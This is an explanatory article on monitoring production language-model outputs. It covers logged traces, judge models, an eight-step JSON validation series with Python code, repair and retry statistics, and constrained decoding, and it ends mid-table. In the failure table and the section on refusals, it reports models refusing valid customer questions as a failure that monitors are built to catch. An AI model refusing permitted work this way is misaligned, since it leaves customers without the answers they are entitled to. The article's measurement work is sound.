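# Monitoring the outputs of language models: format checks, factual consistency and quality scores from judge models

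## What an output monitor records and checks

Many companies now run products on language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. Examples include a help desk that answers customers and a tool that summarises contracts. An output monitor is software that checks what such a product produces after release and tracks how often its outputs fail. Ordinary code checks whether a reply has the format that the company's other software expects. Code cannot check whether a reply agrees with the company's documents or is much longer than it needs to be, so companies use a second language model, called the judge, for this. The judge receives an output together with instructions and returns a verdict.

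Long before language models, companies monitored whether their servers responded, how fast, and how many requests ended in an error. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this operational monitoring and separates it from functionality monitoring, which measures whether the system still works as intended. An application built on a language model can pass every operational check and still work badly, because the model produces a fluent reply whether or not it has the facts, and a wrong reply doesn't cause a software error.

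OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software keeps of its own running. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a field for the type of error. Software fills in this field when the call to the model fails, for instance because of a timeout or a server fault. If the call succeeds, the field stays empty even when the answer is false.

### One request to a support assistant

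Take an invented example, a support assistant for an online shop. A customer writes that she opened the headphones she received three weeks ago, dislikes the sound and wants her money back. The application searches the shop's policy pages, finds the one on returns, and puts it into the prompt along with her question and some standing instructions. According to that page, the shop refunds unopened goods within 30 days of delivery and gives store credit for opened headphones. The model then returns a JSON object (JSON is a plain-text notation for data, with named keys and their values, that other programs can read):

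```json
{
  "answer": "Yes. You are within 30 days of delivery, so you can return the headphones for a full refund.",
  "source_ids": ["returns-04"],
  "category": "returns",
  "refund_due": true
}
```

The customer sees only the text under `answer`. `source_ids` lists the policy pages behind the answer, `category` takes one of a fixed set of values so that the shop can sort its requests, and a payment program reads `refund_due` to decide whether to send money. The object arrived in under a second, every part of it has the right form, and it cites the right page. The operational dashboard counts the request as successful. But the page grants store credit, not a refund, so the object has wrongly promised the customer a refund in writing and instructed the payment program to pay it.

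### The logged record

To catch this, the monitor must keep a record of the request that someone can examine later. In the headphones example, it stores the customer's question, the prompt version, the model version, the text of the policy page and the raw output.

The monitor records the prompt version because teams edit their instructions often, and a jump in failures on the day of an edit strongly suggests that the edit caused it. For the model version, OpenTelemetry has one field for the model that the application requested and another for the model that answered, since a request for "gpt-4" may go to "gpt-4-0613". The monitor keeps the policy page as the model received it, because the shop may rewrite the page later and a judge would then compare the answer with the wrong text. It also keeps the raw output, because if other software adds a missing bracket before the output is logged,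 the failure won't be counted.

The same conventions cover the temperature (a setting for how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next word) and the reason the model stopped, which distinguishes a finished reply from one that hit a length limit. Recording the text of the input and output is opt-in, with a warning that it probably contains personal data, so a team that keeps the defaults gets timings and token counts but no text for a judge model to score. The table of fields for a model call also has no entry for a prompt version, so a team has to add its own.

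Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar based their guide, *AI Evals*, on questions from engineers and product managers they taught. They use "trace" to mean the complete record from the user's query to the final response, including every message, document search and tool use. The support assistant's trace is short, with one search and one model call. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, can leave a trace too long for anyone to read in full.

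### Code checks, then a judge

The monitor first runs code checks, which are tests in ordinary code that always give the same result for the same output. The support assistant needs perhaps half a dozen. They test whether the text parses as JSON and matches a schema, a machine-readable description of the object that specifies the four required keys and the type of each value. They also test whether the category is on the permitted list, whether the search returned every page listed in `source_ids`, and whether the answer is empty or far too long. The headphones reply passes all of these checks.

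*Eval-driven development*, an account by Girme, Miller and colleagues of practice at the travel company Airbnb, recommends this order so that quick tests remove the obvious failures before a judge or a person reviews them. Also, if the object does not parse, there is no `answer` field for the judge to assess. The monitor then sends the judge a sample of the outputs that pass.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a compact definition of a judge that works from fixed material:

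$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here *x* is the output being judged, *C* is its context, and *ŷ* is the verdict. For the headphones, *x* is the answer, *C* is the customer's question and the returns page, and the correct verdict is "fail". In a working monitor, *J* consists of a model, a prompt and sampling settings such as temperature. Changing any of them creates a different judge, whose verdicts may not match the old one's. Because the model's name alone does not identify a judge, the monitor should log the judge's prompt and settings as carefully as it logs the assistant's.

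The main part of the judge's prompt is the rubric, the written criteria for the verdict. Girme and colleagues print a simplified one for the readability of short texts about holiday homes. The judge gives 1 if a text reads cleanly and 0 if it has any problem on a list that includes jargon, a salesy tone and internal company terms. A few worked examples follow, including "This domicile encompasses aquatic amenities", which scores 0. The judge must return its reason along with the score. Code could check some items on the list, such as a ban on final exclamation marks, at almost no cost. OpenTelemetry has fields for storing such a result, including the name of the measure, a label for the score and a free-text explanation.

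Airbnb's engineers advise using a separate judge for each quality, as do Husain and Shankar. Husain and Shankar add that each judge should receive only the parts of the trace it needs, since extra material can make its verdicts worse. A judge of factual consistency, which checks whether the source supports what the output says, needs the returns page, but a judge of courtesy does not.

All of this is single-output scoring, in which the judge scores one output on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two outputs and picks the better one. Many benchmarks for judges use pairs, but a production monitor usually cannot, because the assistant wrote only one reply to the customer. Pairwise comparison is useful when a team runs an old and a new prompt on the same questions to decide which to keep, but it doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable. If both replies wrongly promise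 the refund, a judge can prefer the clearer one, and the customer would still be misinformed. A judge's record on pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well it decides which outputs pass.

### Before release, during the request, and afterwards

A team can run mostly the same checks before release, on questions it has prepared. Husain and Shankar describe these test sets as small, often a hundred examples or somewhat more, covering core features, known edge cases and bugs the team has already fixed. Because the team chose the questions, it can also write down the right answers. The shop could include a question from a customer with opened headphones and require `refund_due` to be false, which a line of code can check without a judge model.

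Live traffic has no reference answers. If a customer asks about a gift card she bought partly with loyalty points, nobody at the shop has written the expected reply. Monitoring after release therefore relies more on judges that work from the source alone. Unlike a prepared test set, it can also find failures that no one anticipated and estimate how common they are among real customers. Rao and colleagues argue that even well-run tests before release fall short because controlled settings leave out the variety of real use and a model can behave differently on the same input from one run to the next. A failure found in live traffic can become a new test case.

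Husain and Shankar use the term guardrails for checks that run before a reply reaches the customer and can stop it, and evaluators for checks that score the reply after it has gone out. A guardrail typically has a few milliseconds to run. When it flags a reply, the application can remove part of the text, refuse to answer or ask the model again, so a false alarm can make the customer lose a good reply. A JSON parser works well as a guardrail because it is fast and predictable. Judge models are slower and less predictable, so they rarely suit this role, although a team that can accept the delay can run one on borderline cases before the reply goes out.

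The shop usually learns about the headphones after the customer has read the promise, so the verdict helps protect the next customer more than this one. But the shop doesn't have to send the money within the second. It could send the answer at once and hold every refund marked `refund_due: true` until a judge has compared the answer with the page.

### What goes wrong, and who finds it

Which qualities deserve a judge? Girme and colleagues answer with a case that they describe as a fictionalized and simplified version of a real one, an assistant for questions about a travel platform's support policies. The team puts 100 inputs through a prototype and reads every output:

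| Failure | Outputs out of 100 | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy details that are not in the source documents | 15 | A judge that receives the source |
| Correct but too verbose | 8 | A length limit in part, otherwise a judge |
| Refusal of a valid question | 5 | A judge that receives the question and the source |
| Broken JSON | 3 | Code |

If no output appears in two rows, 31 of the 100 failed, and a JSON parser finds three of them. A refusal could pass judges of both factual consistency and conciseness, because it can be short and polite and may contain no claim for the source to contradict. The Airbnb walkthrough then adds code checks for JSON and length, and judges for those same two qualities. It mentions no check for wrong refusals, so a team that copied the list would keep missing them.

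The numbers come from a teaching example and don't measure how often assistants fail in general. Other products will have other rows, commonly empty replies, abusive language, personal data that the application pulled from an internal database, and statements that misdescribe the company or a competitor. To find the rows that matter, both guides start with a person reading about a hundred outputs. Girme and colleagues put "eval-driven development" in their title, while Husain and Shankar advise against it, but Husain and Shankar use the term to mean writing checks for failures that a team has only imagined.

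Reading outputs by hand is also still the most common method in practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people with deployed agents how they evaluate them. Only 31 people answered that question, of whom 74% relied on human review, 52% (16 people) used a judge and 42% used rule-based checks. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a newer survey of 1,048 people, mostly from small organisations, reports a similar order. In that survey, 61% used manual review or "vibe checks", 41% used judges and 36% used unit or integration tests, while 11% had no formal process. Judges seem to supplement human readers more than they replace them. Every team Pan and colleagues interviewed that used a judge also had people review outputs.

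### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

One reason to keep people involved is that judges make mistakes, of two kinds with different costs. A judge can pass a bad output, and it can flag a good one, a flag being its verdict that the output fails. To count the mistakes, a team needs outputs that people have already marked good or bad. Husain and Shankar give figures that fit into four cells, with 10 bad outputs and 100 good ones:

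| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is truly bad** | 8 | 2 |
| **Output is truly good** | 5 | 95 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of truly good outputs that it passes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{8}{8+2} = 80\% \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{95}{95+5} = 95\%$$

Husain and Shankar call them the true positive rate and the true negative rate, where "positive" means that an error is present.

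A single figure for agreement with people would hide the difference between a judge's sensitivity and its specificity. A judge that passes everything would agree with the human marks on 100 of the 110 outputs, or 91%. Its specificity would be 100%, but its sensitivity would be zero because it would miss all 10 outputs that people failed.

The two rates also aren't enough to determine how far to trust a particular flag, because that depends on how common bad outputs are. In the table, 5 of the judge's 13 flags are false alarms. If the same 10 bad outputs were among 1,000 good ones, the judge would still catch 8 at the same rates but would raise 50 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven would be a real failure.

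## Format failures: from unparseable text to missing keys

An output has a format failure when its form keeps other software from using it, whether or not the content is right. The shop's website, request sorting and payment program all depend on a JSON object with the right keys.

### Eight tests

Format failures range from a blank reply to a misspelled category, so it helps to split the check into a series of tests. Each test makes sense only for outputs that passed the ones before it.

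1. The output contains something other than spaces and line breaks.
2. The model finished writing it.
3. It parses as JSON.
4. The outermost value is an object and not, say, a list.
5. Every required key is present.
6. Every value has the right type, such as text or true/false.
7. Every value is one that the shop allows, which includes limits on length.
8. The values fit together. For instance, `refund_due` may be true only if `source_ids` lists at least one policy page.

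Test 2 uses the stop reason in the logged record. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, this is `end_turn` for a finished reply and `max_tokens` for one that hit the length limit. Both arrive as successful responses, so the validator has to read this field to tell them apart.

A schema covers tests 4 to 7. The shop's schema is in JSON Schema, a common language for such descriptions:

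```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["answer", "source_ids", "category", "refund_due"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "answer": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 600},
    "source_ids": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
    "category": {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["returns", "shipping", "payment", "other"]},
    "refund_due": {"type": "boolean"}
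  }
}
```

Now suppose the assistant answers the headphones question like this:

```text
[{"answer": "Yes, you can send them back for a refund.",
  "category": "Refunds", "refund_due": "true",}]
```

An engineer who corrects one fault at a time, by hand, finds another at each remaining test:

| Test | Result | Correction before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not empty | Pass | |
| 2. Finished | Pass, the stop reason is `end_turn` | |
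| 3. Parses | Fail, there is a comma after the last value | Delete the comma |
| 4. Object | Fail, the object sits inside a list | Take it out of the list |
| 5. Required keys | Fail, `source_ids` is missing | Add an empty list |
| 6. Types | Fail, `"true"` in quotation marks is text | Remove the quotation marks |
| 7. Allowed values | Fail, "Refunds" is not a category | Change it to "returns" |
| 8. Linked values | Fail, a refund is due but no page supports it | |

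A short validator in Python can run the whole series. It uses `jsonschema`, an open-source library that compares an object with a schema:

```python
import json
from jsonschema import Draft202012Validator

schema_check = Draft202012Validator(SCHEMA)  # the schema above

def first_failure(text, stop_reason):
    if stop_reason == "refusal":
        return "refusal"
    if not text.strip():
        return "1 empty"
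    if stop_reason != "end_turn":
        return "2 unfinished"
    try:
        obj = json.loads(text)
    except json.JSONDecodeError:
        return "3 does not parse"
    if not isinstance(obj, dict):
        return "4 not an object"
    broken = {e.validator for e in schema_check.iter_errors(obj)}
    if "required" in broken:
        return "5 missing key"
    if "type" in broken:
        return "6 wrong type"
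    if broken:
        return "7 value or key not allowed"
    if obj["refund_due"] and not obj["source_ids"]:
        return "8 refund without a policy page"
    return None
```

For the faulty output above, the function returns "3 does not parse", and the other five faults leave no trace in the log.

Test 8 needs its own line of code because a schema can't express many of the rules that link values. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, asked a model to predict how people's ratings would be distributed over 11 options, as shares that sum to 1. The model returned correct JSON, but only 86.2% of its predictions met the requirements, because the shares often did not sum exactly to 1.

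### Cases that need a decision

Chat models often put JSON inside a code fence, the lines of three backticks that mark the start and end of code in formatted text. The JSON may be valid, but the parser rejects the output because of the fence. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a schema in the prompt and checked 3,997 attempts. Of the 1,126 failures, 681 were fenced JSON and only 9 had a sentence in front of the object. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 640 of the fenced outputs, and two other Anthropic models produced none, so the total is weak evidence about models in general.

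Verma found that 48% of the objects passed once the fence was removed. The rest had a second fault, nearly always a text over its length limit. The shop should therefore count a fenced reply as a failure of test 3, remove the fence, run the tests again and log both results.

A key can be present but have the value `null`, which in JSON means no value. Under the shop's schema, `"refund_due": null` passes test 5 and fails test 6. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) counts a null as a missing value, separately from a missing key. When a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 extracted data from 995 messages, 538 outputs contained some error. Of those 538, 0.2% had a missing key and 6.7% had a missing value. A test for keys alone would have passed nearly all the outputs with a missing value. Null can also be legitimate. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* requires every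 key to be present and suggests null for optional ones, so if the shop added an `order_number` key, null could mean that the customer gave no number.

JSON Schema accepts unlisted keys unless `additionalProperties` is false. Verma's validator ignored such keys, but the shop's schema rejects them, so the same output could pass one and fail the other. An extra `confidence` key would be harmless to the shop. But if the model writes `refundDue` instead of `refund_due`, the object has one extra key and one missing key, and the extra key shows that the model misnamed the field rather than omitting it.

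Models sometimes refuse a request for safety reasons and return an apology instead of the object. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal arrives as a successful response with the stop reason `refusal`, and its text may not match the schema. The validator above labels refusals separately because changing the schema won't prevent them. They still count toward the failure total because the customer received no usable object. A model can also refuse inside a valid object, and an output with "I can't help with that" under `answer` can pass all eight tests.

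An answer cut off at the token limit fails test 2 and usually test 3. The remedy is a higher limit or a shorter answer, so the log should record these cases separately from ordinary syntax errors. Blank space can also use up the limit, because JSON permits any amount of it between elements. When Ruiz and colleagues had software enforce the JSON format during generation, their model sometimes wrote line breaks until it reached the limit.

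### What code can repair

Code can safely repair an output if it has only one possible reading. Removing a code fence or a stray comma doesn't change any value, and lower-casing "Returns" doesn't either if no two categories differ only in capitals. Turning the text `"true"` into the Boolean `true` is nearly as safe. Pydantic, the Python validation library that Verma used, makes many such conversions by default, so a team that relies on it may never count the errors it corrects.

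Adding a missing closing bracket is safe if the model finished normally, but it can change the meaning if the model hit the token limit. Suppose `answer` is the last key and the text stops at "You can return opened headphones for a refund", just before "only if they are faulty". Code that adds a quotation mark and a bracket produces an object that passes tests 3 to 8 but misstates the refund policy to the customer. Test 2 prevents this only if it runs before the repair.

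Code can't repair a missing key without inventing its value. If `refund_due` is missing and the program fills in `false`, a customer may not get money she is owed, and if it fills in `true`, the shop may pay money it doesn't owe. The application has to ask the model again or pass the request to a person.

Even a careful repair can let through poor content. In *templar* (2026), a system that drafts templates for radiology reports, strict parsing rejected 115 outputs. A fallback kept only the complete parts, which prevented 12 calls from failing outright. But 80.7% of the recovered parts were duplicates, compared with 5.0% in outputs from locally run models that parsed directly. Some models had repeated themselves at length before the text broke off. A monitor should mark repaired outputs so that the team can compare their quality with the rest.

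*Springdrift* (2026) objects more broadly that repair rules pile up and hide gradual format changes, such as renamed keys. It uses strict validation and a retry instead. Logging every repair answers much of this objection, because a rise in logged repairs reveals that the format has changed.

Some teams have a model repair the JSON. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to fix only the JSON and preserve the content character for character. The model may still change the content despite this instruction. On a similar task, Ruiz and colleagues used a second model to split reasoning into steps and found that it sometimes rephrased or shortened the text. Code can catch many of these changes by checking that each value in the repaired object also occurs in the raw output.

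### Which rate, divided by what

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests in a day, with one first attempt for each:

| Rate | Outputs counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | 9,750 that parse, all of them objects | 10,000 first attempts | 97.5% |
| Schema pass rate | 9,560 that match the schema | 9,750 parsed objects | 98.1% |
| Presence rate of `refund_due` | 9,650 that have the key | 9,750 parsed objects | 99.0% |
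| First-attempt pass rate | 9,500 that pass all eight tests | 10,000 first attempts | 95.0% |
| Pass rate after repair | 9,650 that pass before or after repair by code | 10,000 first attempts | 96.5% |

The first-attempt pass rate is the best single measure of how well the model and prompt produce the format, while the rate after repair better reflects what the shop's software receives. The other rates help locate a fault. For example, if only the presence rate of `refund_due` falls, a recent prompt edit may have dropped that key from the instructions.

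Rates that leave out unparsed outputs can mislead. If outputs with missing keys stopped parsing, the schema pass rate would rise although no more outputs were usable. A dashboard should show such a rate beside the parse rate or divide by all first attempts. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) do the latter in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, which tested 21 models on 5,000 text records with the schema in the prompt. Parse failures were below 2% for 19 models, and the median model matched the schema 97.5% of the time. The rate also depends on the input. GPT-5.4 passed about 99.9% of the time on those texts but 86.9% on 115 meeting transcripts, which were longer.

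Retries add another denominator. Each run in Verma's experiment had three steps, with up to three retries per step. The pass rate was 75.7% for first attempts and 71.8% for all attempts, while 97.4% of runs eventually completed all three steps. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator. Pooling different models can be just as misleading. Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the failure rate per attempt drops from 28.2% to 9.3%.

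The schema also affects the failure rate. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often wrote answers of 417 to 500 characters where the limit was 400. When Verma checked the model's 178 stored outputs against looser length limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. The shop should check how long good answers usually are before it settles on a 600-character limit.

### Retries

If 5% of first attempts fail and a retry is an independent draw, then 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, fail twice. Real failures are rarely independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt on a particular input fails, and let *f* be the average of *p* over all inputs. If the retry simply repeats the request, the share that fails both times is the average of *p*²:

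$$f_{\text{after one retry}} = \overline{p^2} = f^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

The variance, Var(*p*), measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. If every input has a 5% chance of failure, the variance is zero and the failure rate after one retry is 0.25%. If instead 4% of inputs always fail and the others fail about 1% of the time, first attempts still fail 5% of the time, but the rate after one retry is 4.01%, and further retries can't bring it below 4%.

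The shop can tell the two situations apart by checking its log for the share of retries that fail, which is about 5% in the first case and about 80% in the second.

Most applications add the error message to the retry, which can change its chance of passing. In Verma's experiment, all 475 first attempts by Haiku 4.5 failed, and each output was wrapped in a code fence. After the model received the error, 240 of the second attempts passed, and within three retries 451 of the 475 cases had passed. In the remaining 24, the same field exceeded its length limit on every attempt. This was partly because the error message reported only a parsing problem while the output was fenced. In most of these cases, the model received the message about length only once before the retries ran out. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the error message, but did not test whether that helps.

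Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, measured repair across 21 models. The experiment compared JSON with TOON, a newer notation designed to use fewer tokens. Each model did four tasks ten times at temperature 0, and after a wrong output it received that output and the error text, up to three times. An output counted as correct only if its data matched a reference, so the figures combine format errors with wrong content:

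| Task | JSON, first attempt | JSON, after repair | TOON, first attempt | TOON, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of users | 94.8% | 94.8% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Order with a list of items | 81.9% | 81.9% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Company with departments and employees | 18.6% | 43.8% | 0.0% | 48.6% |
| Invoice | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 52.4% |

For plain JSON, up to three extra attempts gained nothing on three of the four tasks, much as the formula predicts for inputs that always fail. The models had not seen TOON in training, so its large gains probably came from what the error text revealed about the notation. These gains required many more tokens, with the TOON invoice using 3,626 on average, against 1,723 for JSON.

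The benefit of repair also varied by model. Across the four JSON tasks, DeepSeek-V3 went from 75% to 100%, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 75%. Four tasks are too few to predict how often retries would fix the support assistant's output. The shop would learn more by replaying a few hundred of its own logged failures.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose the shop tries a new prompt on 3,000 questions and every output passes. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If each output fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%:

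$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 outputs contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1% or more, 3,000 outputs would contain no failures at most 5% of the time. If the shop handles 100,000 requests a month, the test result is still compatible with up to about 100 faulty objects a month. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would require about 30,000 outputs without a failure.

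Small tests leave much more uncertainty about the failure rate. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of security problems in research software, none of GPT-5.6's 250 findings needed schema repair, while 7 of GLM-5.2's did. Even with no repairs in 250 findings, GPT-5.6's true repair rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

The bound also depends on the test questions resembling later traffic and on each one adding new information. If the 3,000 outputs came from 100 questions asked 30 times each, the evidence about new questions would be closer to that from 100 outputs, for which the bound is about 3%. If none of the questions concerned a gift card, every gift-card question could fail in later traffic and the test would still have found no failures.

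## Enforcing a schema during generation, and wrong values in valid JSON

Validation and retries deal with format failures after they happen. Constrained decoding prevents most of these failures by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the schema. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a model writes one at a time.) But the schema contains no facts about the shop's policy, so a reply can match the schema and still promise the wrong refund.

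### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. With constrained decoding, the software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop that follows:

1. The software finds where the text so far stands in the grammar.
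2. It works out the set *A* of tokens that can come next without breaking the rules.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every token outside *A* to zero and picks from the rest.
5. It adds the chosen token to the text and starts again, until it picks the token that ends the output.

If *p*(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t*, the new probability of an allowed token is

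$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}$$

Suppose the shop cuts its schema down to one field, `refund_due`, which must be true or false:

| Text so far | Tokens that can come next | Some blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{`, `{"`, blank space | `Yes`, `[`, a code fence |
| `{"` | `refund`, `ref` | `answer`, `}` |
| `{"refund` | `_due`, `_` | `Due`, `{` |
| `{"refund_due":` | `true`, `false`, blank space | a quotation mark, `null` |
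| `{"refund_due": true` | `}`, blank space | a comma |
| `{"refund_due": true}` | The token that ends the output | `Note`, `{` |

Enforcing the schema during generation prevents code fences, renamed keys and trailing commas, but not wrong values. Suppose the model has read that opened headphones get store credit, and it must now fill in a Boolean field that orders a refund when true. It gives 70% probability to a quotation mark, because it is about to write "store credit only", 18% to `true` and 12% to `false`. Without the constraint, most replies would contain text where the schema requires a Boolean, and the application would ask again. With the constraint, the model can't choose the quotation mark, so `true` rises to 60% and `false` to 40%. Most replies are then valid objects that order a refund, and a parser won't catch the error.

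The grammar can also save time. After `{"ref`, only one key is possible, so the software can fill in the rest without running the model. Geng and colleagues tested Guidance, an open-source tool that does this, on schemas for function calls. It took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 with no constraint. Two other tools, llama.cpp and Outlines, took about 30.

### What the providers guarantee

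*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, August 2024) reports results from the company's own test of complex schemas. The older model gpt-4-0613 scored below 40%. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to follow schemas, scored 93%, and constrained decoding raised that to 100%. The test measured only whether outputs matched the schema, and OpenAI warned in the same announcement that the values could still be wrong.

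OpenAI promises in its current guide that responses will always match the schema, but lists refusals and the token limit as exceptions. Anthropic announced its own version in November 2025, in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, and its documentation now says that responses will match "in most cases". Besides refusals and truncation, Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalization of listed values, so a model may write "Gift Card" where the schema has "Gift card". Such a reply arrives without an error, but a strict validator will reject it.

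Google's *Structured outputs* guide describes responses that adhere to the supplied schema, although its code examples still validate each reply. The GDELT Project's *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* describes one user's experience. With some prompts, up to half of Gemini's JSON objects were invalid. After the switch to an enforced schema, the output became "nearly flawless", but the account gives no error rate.

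### Failures that remain

No provider supports all of JSON Schema. The shop's schema limits `answer` to 1–600 characters, and Anthropic's API returns an error for a schema with such limits. Most of the helpers in Anthropic's libraries move the limits into the field's description before sending the schema. The model may still write 700 characters, so the shop has to check the reply against its original schema.

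Some open-source tools accept a schema but enforce only part of it, without returning an error that would alert the team to the unsupported parts. Geng and colleagues ran four of these tools on 43 categories of the official JSON Schema test suite. XGrammar let through at least one invalid object in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one.

They also tried nearly 10,000 schemas from real software. On the hardest group they tested, OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the schemas, but its output matched every schema it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69%, and its output matched 41% of those. The tools ran a much smaller model than OpenAI's, and all these versions date from around the end of 2024. Support has since grown. For instance, Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* lists numeric limits and recursive schemas among its additions.

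Refusals and truncation can still occur because neither depends on which tokens the grammar allows. Endless blank space is also possible, at least in JSON mode, an older OpenAI option that enforces JSON syntax without a particular schema. OpenAI warns that if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write blank space until it reaches the token limit. This probably happens because the mask removes the words the model would otherwise have written, and blank space is among the few tokens left. A very high token count with almost no visible text is a good sign of this fault.

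A schema can also require a value that the input doesn't supply. OpenAI's guide warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. If a customer writes only "hello", the shop's assistant must still put true or false under `refund_due`. The shop could allow `null` there and tell the model when to use it.

### How often valid objects contain wrong values

Singh and colleagues measured this gap with the schema in the prompt, but they did not enforce it in the main test. Their benchmark has 5,000 text records, 115 meeting transcripts and 209 records from scanned or otherwise complex PDF pages. The models received all of these as text, so their ability to process images or speech did not affect the scores.

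The benchmark has seven metrics. The JSON pass rate is the share of outputs that parse and match the schema. Value accuracy, the main one, compares individual values with a reference answer:

$$\text{value accuracy} = \frac{\text{reference values that the output reproduces exactly}}{\text{all values in the reference}}$$

If the reference gives a director's name, the nationality "American" and `false` for whether he is alive, an output that differs only in giving "United States" as the nationality scores 2 out of 3. A softer metric gives partial credit for shared words. Singh and colleagues call it faithfulness, although it compares the output with the reference answer rather than the source. Three more metrics cover missing keys, extra keys and wrong types, and the last metric is the share of objects that are fully correct.

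Over all three kinds of record, GPT-5.4 had a JSON pass rate of 0.993 and a value accuracy of 0.798. Text records dominate these averages. The best value accuracy for each kind of record was much less even:

| Records | Best model | JSON pass rate | Value accuracy | Credit for shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Image transcripts | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
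| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

Format failures explain little of the low value accuracy on meeting transcripts, even though an output that breaks the schema scores zero for all its values. Among the meeting outputs that followed the schema, value accuracy was only about 28%. The transcripts averaged 7,373 tokens, compared with 919 for the text records, and details were easy to lose. In one meeting the participants set a target age of 15 to 35 years, and a model returned "25 to 35".

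The scoring is also strict enough to make the models look worse than they are. It marks "First of December" wrong if the reference has "December 1st", and it marks correct list items wrong if they are in a different order. For text records, an output whose structure differs much from the reference gets no credit for any of its values. If the reference has six values, two extra ones are enough for this to happen. On meetings, the large difference between exact matches and shared words suggests that many of the "wrong" values were at least partly right.

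Singh and colleagues also switched off reasoning, the working-out that some models do before they reply, wherever the provider allowed it. They included their own model, Interfaze-Beta, in the ranking, and it came sixth of 21. The benchmark is good evidence that outputs can pass a format check and still contain wrong values, but its percentages don't estimate how often a support assistant would be wrong.

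A small additional test turned enforcement on for three models and the 115 meeting transcripts:

| Model | JSON pass rate, prompt only | With enforcement | Value accuracy, prompt only | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

No model reached 100%, and GPT-5.4 got worse. Truncation is a possible cause, since the benchmark capped outputs at 2,048 tokens. The benchmark has so few records that GPT-5.4's drop amounts to about seven outputs. Value accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if enforcement corrects the format but doesn't affect how the model reads the transcript.

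### Do constraints make the answers worse?

Some researchers argue that enforcing a schema itself causes some of the wrong values. A mask can make the model produce wording it otherwise would not, and a strict schema may leave it no room to work out the answer. Others argue that a mask removes only invalid tokens, so enforcement should not make the answers worse if the schema and prompt are well designed.

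*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic extract data from 35 PDF documents. The five schemas ranged from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for company financial filings. Each model processed every document once with the schema in the prompt and once with the provider's schema enforcement. Enforcement lowered the number of valid outputs from 107 to 77 out of 210.

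Of the 30 lost outputs, 26 were résumés, because every provider rejected the résumé schema. On the other documents, the count fell from 81 to 77. The financial filings produced no valid output either way.

Results on the remaining documents were mixed. On research papers, the share of fields that GPT-5.2 got right rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 49.0% to zero. On credit agreements, GPT-5's share fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may have competed with attention to the document. But an invalid output scores zero on every field, so two failed documents out of ten could account for GPT-5's entire drop. *ExtractBench* is therefore much stronger evidence that providers reject or mishandle complex schemas than that constraints make models read less accurately.

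More direct evidence comes from Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, which concerns very small models that can run on a phone or laptop. In the main experiment, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters solved 1,000 short problems each, on subjects such as arithmetic and logic. Ray compared JSON requested in the prompt with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer:

| Share of outputs | Prompt only | Enforced schema |
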